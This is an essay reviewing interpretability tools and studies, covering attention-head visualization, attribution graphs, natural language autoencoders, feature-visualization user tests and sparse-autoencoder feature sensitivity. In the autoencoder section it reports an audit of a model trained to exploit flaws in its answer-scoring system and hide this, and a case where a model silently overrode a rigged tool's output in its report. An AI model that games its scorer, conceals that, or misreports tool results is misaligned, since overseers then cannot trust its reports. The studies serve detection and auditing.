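One was a kind of induction head, which continues sequences that have occurred before. When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", an ordinary induction head attends to "Sally" and makes it a more likely next token. But in a passage of verse, this head attended from "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream", which suggested that it matched rhymes. When Luger and colleagues split the score, the leading pair consisted of a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted another line break, copying as any induction head does. The split identifies what drove the attention in this passage, but the case study doesn't test a version with "dream" swapped for a word that doesn't rhyme, so how consistently the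 head follows rhyme remains open.

Earlier work had found that another head helped measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues browsed ordinary passages, they saw that it also attended between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters when they plotted the head's activations. This made them fairly confident that the head was polysemantic, though they note that such plots can mislead and that splitting the head into three working parts would be a more direct test.

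The head's year behaviour seemed to cover everything from 1000 to 1999, and both the passages and the feature pairs fitted this description. Luger and colleagues then put one year after another into a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither display had revealed this limit, and it took the systematic sweep to show that the description was wrong as a general rule. The researchers don't explain why the limit falls at 1986.

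The answer-selection head was harder to interpret. Earlier work had found that it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its top-activating passages contained such a question. Its plot was a single cloud with no clusters. Feature pairs from several passages suggested that the head more generally finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it when the model is about to use it. However, the pairs involved completely different features in different passages, so the head might have one behaviour or many similar ones.

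Luger and colleagues took the feature for "correct answer" and looked for others that the head's key calculation treats as similar. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which point in nearly unrelated directions elsewhere in the model. Their best guess is that the head does one thing, but they "aren't fully convinced". They have examined only a few examples, and their description is too loose for any example to clearly contradict.

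The last head seemed at first to connect places, people and teams. In one passage it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for, so Luger and colleagues wondered whether the head avoids obvious pairs. They typed in their own sentences, and in one that listed countries, the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

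The head's internal calculations fit this result. Luger and colleagues compared the direction of each country's query with the directions of the cities' keys, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. Before the head processes them, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head turns a positive similarity into a negative one.

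When they returned to ordinary text, many passages still did not clearly fit. In one passage, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the odd-one-out idea predicts. The median for the other African countries was 0.27, well above Zambia's figure but far below Ivory Coast's, so the experiment supports the idea without fully explaining the original example.

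These reports are more informative than a polished demonstration because they include wrong descriptions and unresolved cases. But we can't tell from them how much HeadVis contributed, because its builders chose the heads and nobody tried to explain the same heads without the tool. The decisive experiments on years and cities needed access to the model but no elaborate display. The idea of running them seems to have come from the display, though a researcher reading printed lists of attention weights might have had the same idea, perhaps more slowly.

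### Shared pages and files

Other researchers can now repeat much of this work with circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Hanna and colleagues that computes attribution graphs, displays them for annotation, and runs the interventions. They used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2, a small model from Google. At first, "Austin" was the most likely answer, at 44%. After they suppressed the Texas features and amplified the California ones, "Sacramento" became the most likely, at 30%. This replication matters more than another example from Claude would, because anyone can download Gemma-2 and check the result.

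People who don't write code can use the same method on Neuronpedia, a public website of interpretability tools. A user types a prompt and receives a graph within seconds (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). A graph's link can include the user's labels and groups, so a colleague who opens it sees the same annotated circuit. Neuronpedia also published a common file format and a program that checks files against it, and researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI uploaded graphs of other models. Users generated almost 5,000 graphs in about two weeks, though that count doesn't measure how many they understood. Hanna and colleagues still call labelling and grouping "highly manual". *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* proposes grouping features by how they respond to varied prompts, but reports results on only two circuits, both about capitals.

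HeadVis followed a similar path. Anthropic's *headvis* repository, which Anthropic doesn't maintain, contains the display and exact specifications for its data files, but users must write most of the code that extracts data from their own model. The release also omits the function that ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, which Luger and colleagues used to trace the Zambian features. In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had prepared the data for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Each head has a page that people can link to or embed in an article, and the data are free to download.

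Such links let a reader who doubts a label open the dashboard and look for counterexamples, which a static figure rarely allows. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims. Shared data make both qualities easier to achieve.

### Explaining activations in words

Luger and colleagues remark that a written description of the answer-selection head would have let them test every example against it. A rival approach produces written descriptions directly, although of single activations instead of whole heads. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor,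 receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*text*)‖²

where *h* is the original activation and *R*(*text*) is the reconstruction.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or truthful. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this mainly by first training both models on summaries written by Claude. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The remaining 20% to 40% is a rough measure of what the texts leave out, which is relevant to the complaint that words lose information.

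The explanations became more informative during training, measured by how well a reader could use them to recover facts such as a user's occupation. The most practical result comes from an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The grading rules gave explicit credit for evidence from inside the model, which suits this kind of tool. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained documents describing the flaws, search alone worked well and the explanations added nothing.

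The explanations also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. In their models, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied other models and found that unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, but also found that long training could worsen performance on some audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), another critique, points to a basic limit of the training goal, which is that a text can contain enough clues to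 pick out an activation without explaining what the model does with it.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ends the next line with "rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Instead, their graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. An experiment supported this finding. When they activated features for another word at the line break, the model usually wrote a line that led to that word.

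Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the study on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit in plain English, so nobody had to interpret dashboards. To test the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the text to match. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. The intervention made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

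Text makes it easy to state a hypothesis, search for it across many tokens, and edit it for an experiment. Readers can also check claims about the input against the input and catch an invented quotation at once. Claims about the model's internal state are harder to check, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Readers also can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence. An attribution graph takes longer to read, but it shows specific features, and experimenters can use it to predict the effect of suppressing those features.

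Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both methods to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a software tool's output. They had rigged the tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The written explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and that its final answer depended more on them than on the tool's result.

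## Tests of whether visualizations inform or mislead

The researchers in these case reports judged for themselves whether a display had taught them anything. A stricter check is to show people a display and then ask them a question with a known answer about the network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* said that interfaces must not lead people to false conclusions, but left such checks to future work. Researchers at the University of Tübingen soon ran them for feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit.

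### Two experiments on GoogLeNet

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked which activated it more. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is an image network like GoogLeNet.) Beside the photographs were nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that minimally activated it. The reference images were generated pictures in some trials and real photographs in others.

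The ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with generated pictures and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for generated pictures and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is all that a semantic dictionary shows for each channel, the scores fell to about 65% for generated pictures and 73% for photographs.

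People who knew image networks well did no better than others. Channels that researchers had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones. The questions were also about photographs, which could be seen as giving photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how a network responds to natural images, and that seems right.

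But the task doesn't test whether generated pictures separate the cause of an activation from what usually appears with it, which is the main advantage claimed for them. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs' faces can pick out another dog without knowing whether the eyes, the snout or the fur activates the channel.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, placing a plain square where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. This is a stricter test because both copies come from the same photograph, so participants can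 no longer rely on a general resemblance to the reference images and have to know which part of the photograph matters.

The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the study's first authors. Accuracy was about 68% with generated pictures and 66 to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. With no reference images, people scored 60%, probably because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible scored 63%. The experts, who had designed the task, did only one to six percentage points better than the crowdworkers.

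Some of the difficulty came from the channels. One seemed to respond to yellow and black, and participants did well on it. For another, neither the photographs nor the generated pictures suggested a clear pattern. The squares also had a fixed size, so they often covered several things at once. Generated pictures may therefore still isolate the cause for some channels, but across a random sample they did so no better than photographs, even in a network with unusually meaningful neurons.

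### What the extremes leave out

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then looked for a similar gap between pictures and behaviour in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They generated a picture for each class, such as "cat", ran it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those for real photographs. If *s* is the average similarity between two sets of activations, their score for a layer amounts to

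score = (*s*(picture, same class) − *s*(different classes)) / (*s*(same class) − *s*(different classes))

A score of 1 means the generated cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

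Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is a little too broad, since they tested visualizations of whole classes, and a visualization meant to isolate one cause should lack some of what photographs contain. But networks also process the visualizations and photographs differently in layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. A good visualization of a cat should at least contain parts of a cat, so those layers should respond to it similarly to a photograph of one.

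They also proved a theorem about what anyone can infer from such pictures. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation for an image *x*. The theorem assumes that feature visualization works perfectly and gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, *f*(max) and *f*(min). The viewer then has to predict *f*(*x*) for a new image. Someone who always guesses halfway between the two values will never be wrong by more than

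(*f*(max) − *f*(min)) / 2

According to the theorem, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error than this. For any unit, there is another that has exactly the same visualization but behaves very differently on other images, and the viewer can't tell which of them the network contains. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether the unit's activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

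A hypothetical unit with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. Its activation is 0 when the input is 0, and 1 when the input is 1. In between, it might rise steadily, or it might barely rise until the input reaches 0.99 and then shoot up. At an input of 0.9, the activation is 0.9 in the first case and almost 0 in the second, but the visualization is the same. The ambiguity disappears if the viewer already knows that the activation follows a straight line, but even that is not enough for realistic inputs with many pixels.

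The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and an ordinary trained network may be much more regular. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted activations well above chance, although only for photographs with activations near the two extremes, where this kind of picture should help most. The theorem also doesn't apply to a viewer who has other evidence, such as photographs with intermediate activations or the results of an experiment.

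Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for suggesting hypotheses in exploratory work, but not for confirming them, and they advise researchers to combine it with other methods. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis in much this way.

### More recognizable pictures

VITAL, the newer method that makes a picture's activations resemble those of real photographs, addresses some of these problems. To visualize a neuron inside the network, Görgün and colleagues collect the patches of photographs that activate it most. They then multiply each activation they want to match by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron. Without this step, a picture for a neuron that detects birds' beaks might include grass because many photographs of birds do.

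In one study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than those from earlier methods, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct class. The ratings for inner neurons are weaker evidence because participants judged how well each picture matched the patches that most activated the neuron, and VITAL builds its pictures to match such patches.

Görgün and colleagues also tested 42 people with a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' protocol. For nine inner neurons of the network ResNet50, participants were correct 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with a rival method, MACO, and 87.3% with the older wave-based method. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants scored only about 68% with a wave-based method, so the new questions were probably much easier, and the two sets of scores are not comparable. In the new study, the researchers did not test anyone with photographs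 alone. The results support the claim that VITAL improves on other generated pictures, but people might have done just as well with the patches VITAL works from.

### Features that miss similar text

Feature dashboards for language models avoid the artefacts of generated pictures, but they show only passages that activated the feature. If every passage mentions a watermelon, a researcher will naturally conclude that the feature represents watermelons, but the feature might not activate on half of all sentences about watermelons.

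Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a way to measure this. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples, and estimate it as

sensitivity = similar new texts that activate the feature / similar new texts tested

In one test, a language model was given 15 passages that activated each feature and asked to write ten new ones like them. The feature's score was the number of new passages that activated it. The language model never saw a label for the feature, so a poor label couldn't lower the score.

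One known cause of low sensitivity is that sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. If one feature represents mathematics and another represents algebra, the autoencoder can use one fewer feature by leaving the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. The mathematics feature's dashboard would still look clear, since every passage on it would be about mathematics, but it would not show that algebra was missing.

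Tian and colleagues studied a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2. Of the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, most had a sensitivity above 0.5, but 82 scored 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

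They also checked whether the generated texts were really similar to a feature's activating passages by asking people to compare them without knowing where each text came from. These people judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Badly written test texts are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

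The 82 features are only about 6% of the interpretable ones, so a clear dashboard is usually a fair guide to similar text. But the study left out rare features and features that stopped activating when their passages were cut to about 20 tokens. In the largest autoencoders, roughly four-fifths of the features were excluded for these reasons, and they could be more or less sensitive than those tested. Even a small share of insensitive features matters if a researcher relies on one of them. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it activates on only some harmful requests, studying it shows how the model handles those, not harmful requests in general.

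A dashboard can also suggest the wrong role for a feature. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what activates a feature with what the feature does to the model's output. The two interpretations differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's results on an openly available model. They found features and used them to change the output, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

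### From inspecting to intervening

One remedy for displays that can mislead is to let users test what they suggest. SemanticLens is a web-based tool that lists the features behind a decision and lets users turn each one up or down. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use it to find faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven of the eight had never used this kind of control.

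In the first task, writing placed in a picture made CLIP misclassify it. In the second, CLIP predicted lower-status jobs when a woman replaced a man in a picture. For each task, participants first saw only the features, ranked by attribution and illustrated with example images. They then received a slider for each feature, which changed its activation *a* to

*a*′ = *a* × (1 + *m*)

Setting *m* to −1 switches the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles its activation.

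Before they had the sliders, all eight participants looked for associations between features and predictions. With the sliders, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis first. Seven mainly switched off features they suspected. One participant who also amplified a feature reduced the score for the wrong label, "zebra", from 72% to 11% and raised the correct one, "banana", to 80%. Labarta and colleagues note that their interface may have encouraged switching features off, because it ranked them by their contribution to the wrong answer.

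The participants' reasons for trusting a finding also changed. At first, two expressed strong trust because the explanation seemed plausible and coherent. After using the sliders, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded, and three wanted further validation, such as results on a full test set. The model's response is a better basis for trust than plausibility, but it supports only part of an explanation. If switching off a feature labelled "woman" changes a prediction from "nurse" to "doctor", the feature affected that prediction, but it might still represent something other than women.

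Every participant corrected both faults, but one fixed the first after four attempts without identifying the problem or the feature that caused it. Victor's objection to the font tool applies here too.

The participants were fairly cautious about what they had achieved. Three worried that changing one feature might affect others, and three pointed out that correcting one image doesn't show that the correction works elsewhere. Two thought large changes could damage the model's overall performance. Only one participant understood what the slider did to the activation. Others thought, for example, that it changed the model's weights.

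Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show how much the sliders helped. Participants always used the version without sliders first, so they had already had time to study each case. The faults were also easy to spot because the writing was visible in the picture. One participant asked for a task they could not have solved on their own.

### Brief tests and long use

Anyone who regards interfaces as thinking tools could object that these experiments measure the wrong thing. Carter and Nielsen proposed judging such tools by their long-term use, but Zimmermann and colleagues' participants typically spent four to nine seconds on each question. They couldn't trace a channel to earlier layers, compare it with its neighbours, or test their own photographs.

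The reply is right that a low score on single pictures doesn't show that months with an interactive system would teach a researcher nothing. It does less to defend the pictures. A semantic dictionary still depends on accurate pictures, and in the 2020 experiments photographs were more informative. General experience didn't close the gap, since Borowski and colleagues' experts did no better than beginners. (Those experts knew image networks or feature visualization in general, and had not spent months studying GoogLeNet's channels.)

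More time doesn't always help either. A researcher could study the dashboard of an insensitive feature for a year and never see the similar texts it doesn't activate on. With repeated use, the wrong label might even come to seem more natural. It helps to be able to run a test that could prove the label wrong.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) gave five PhD students 30 minutes with SAEfarer, a tool for exploring the features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. The page for each feature showed short excerpts that activated the feature, and a box where users could enter their own text. The students found some features' behaviour hard to reproduce with test text. One reason is that words outside an excerpt can influence the activations within it, so the same excerpt may produce different activations when a user pastes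 it into the box. Several students asked to see the whole article, and some began to doubt the quality of the sparse autoencoder.

In this case, the interactive part of the tool exposed a problem that the excerpts had hidden, which supports the view that an interface can do more than a set of pictures. But participants used SAEfarer for only 30 minutes and SemanticLens for only 40, and neither study compared them with people who had the same access to the model but a plainer display.
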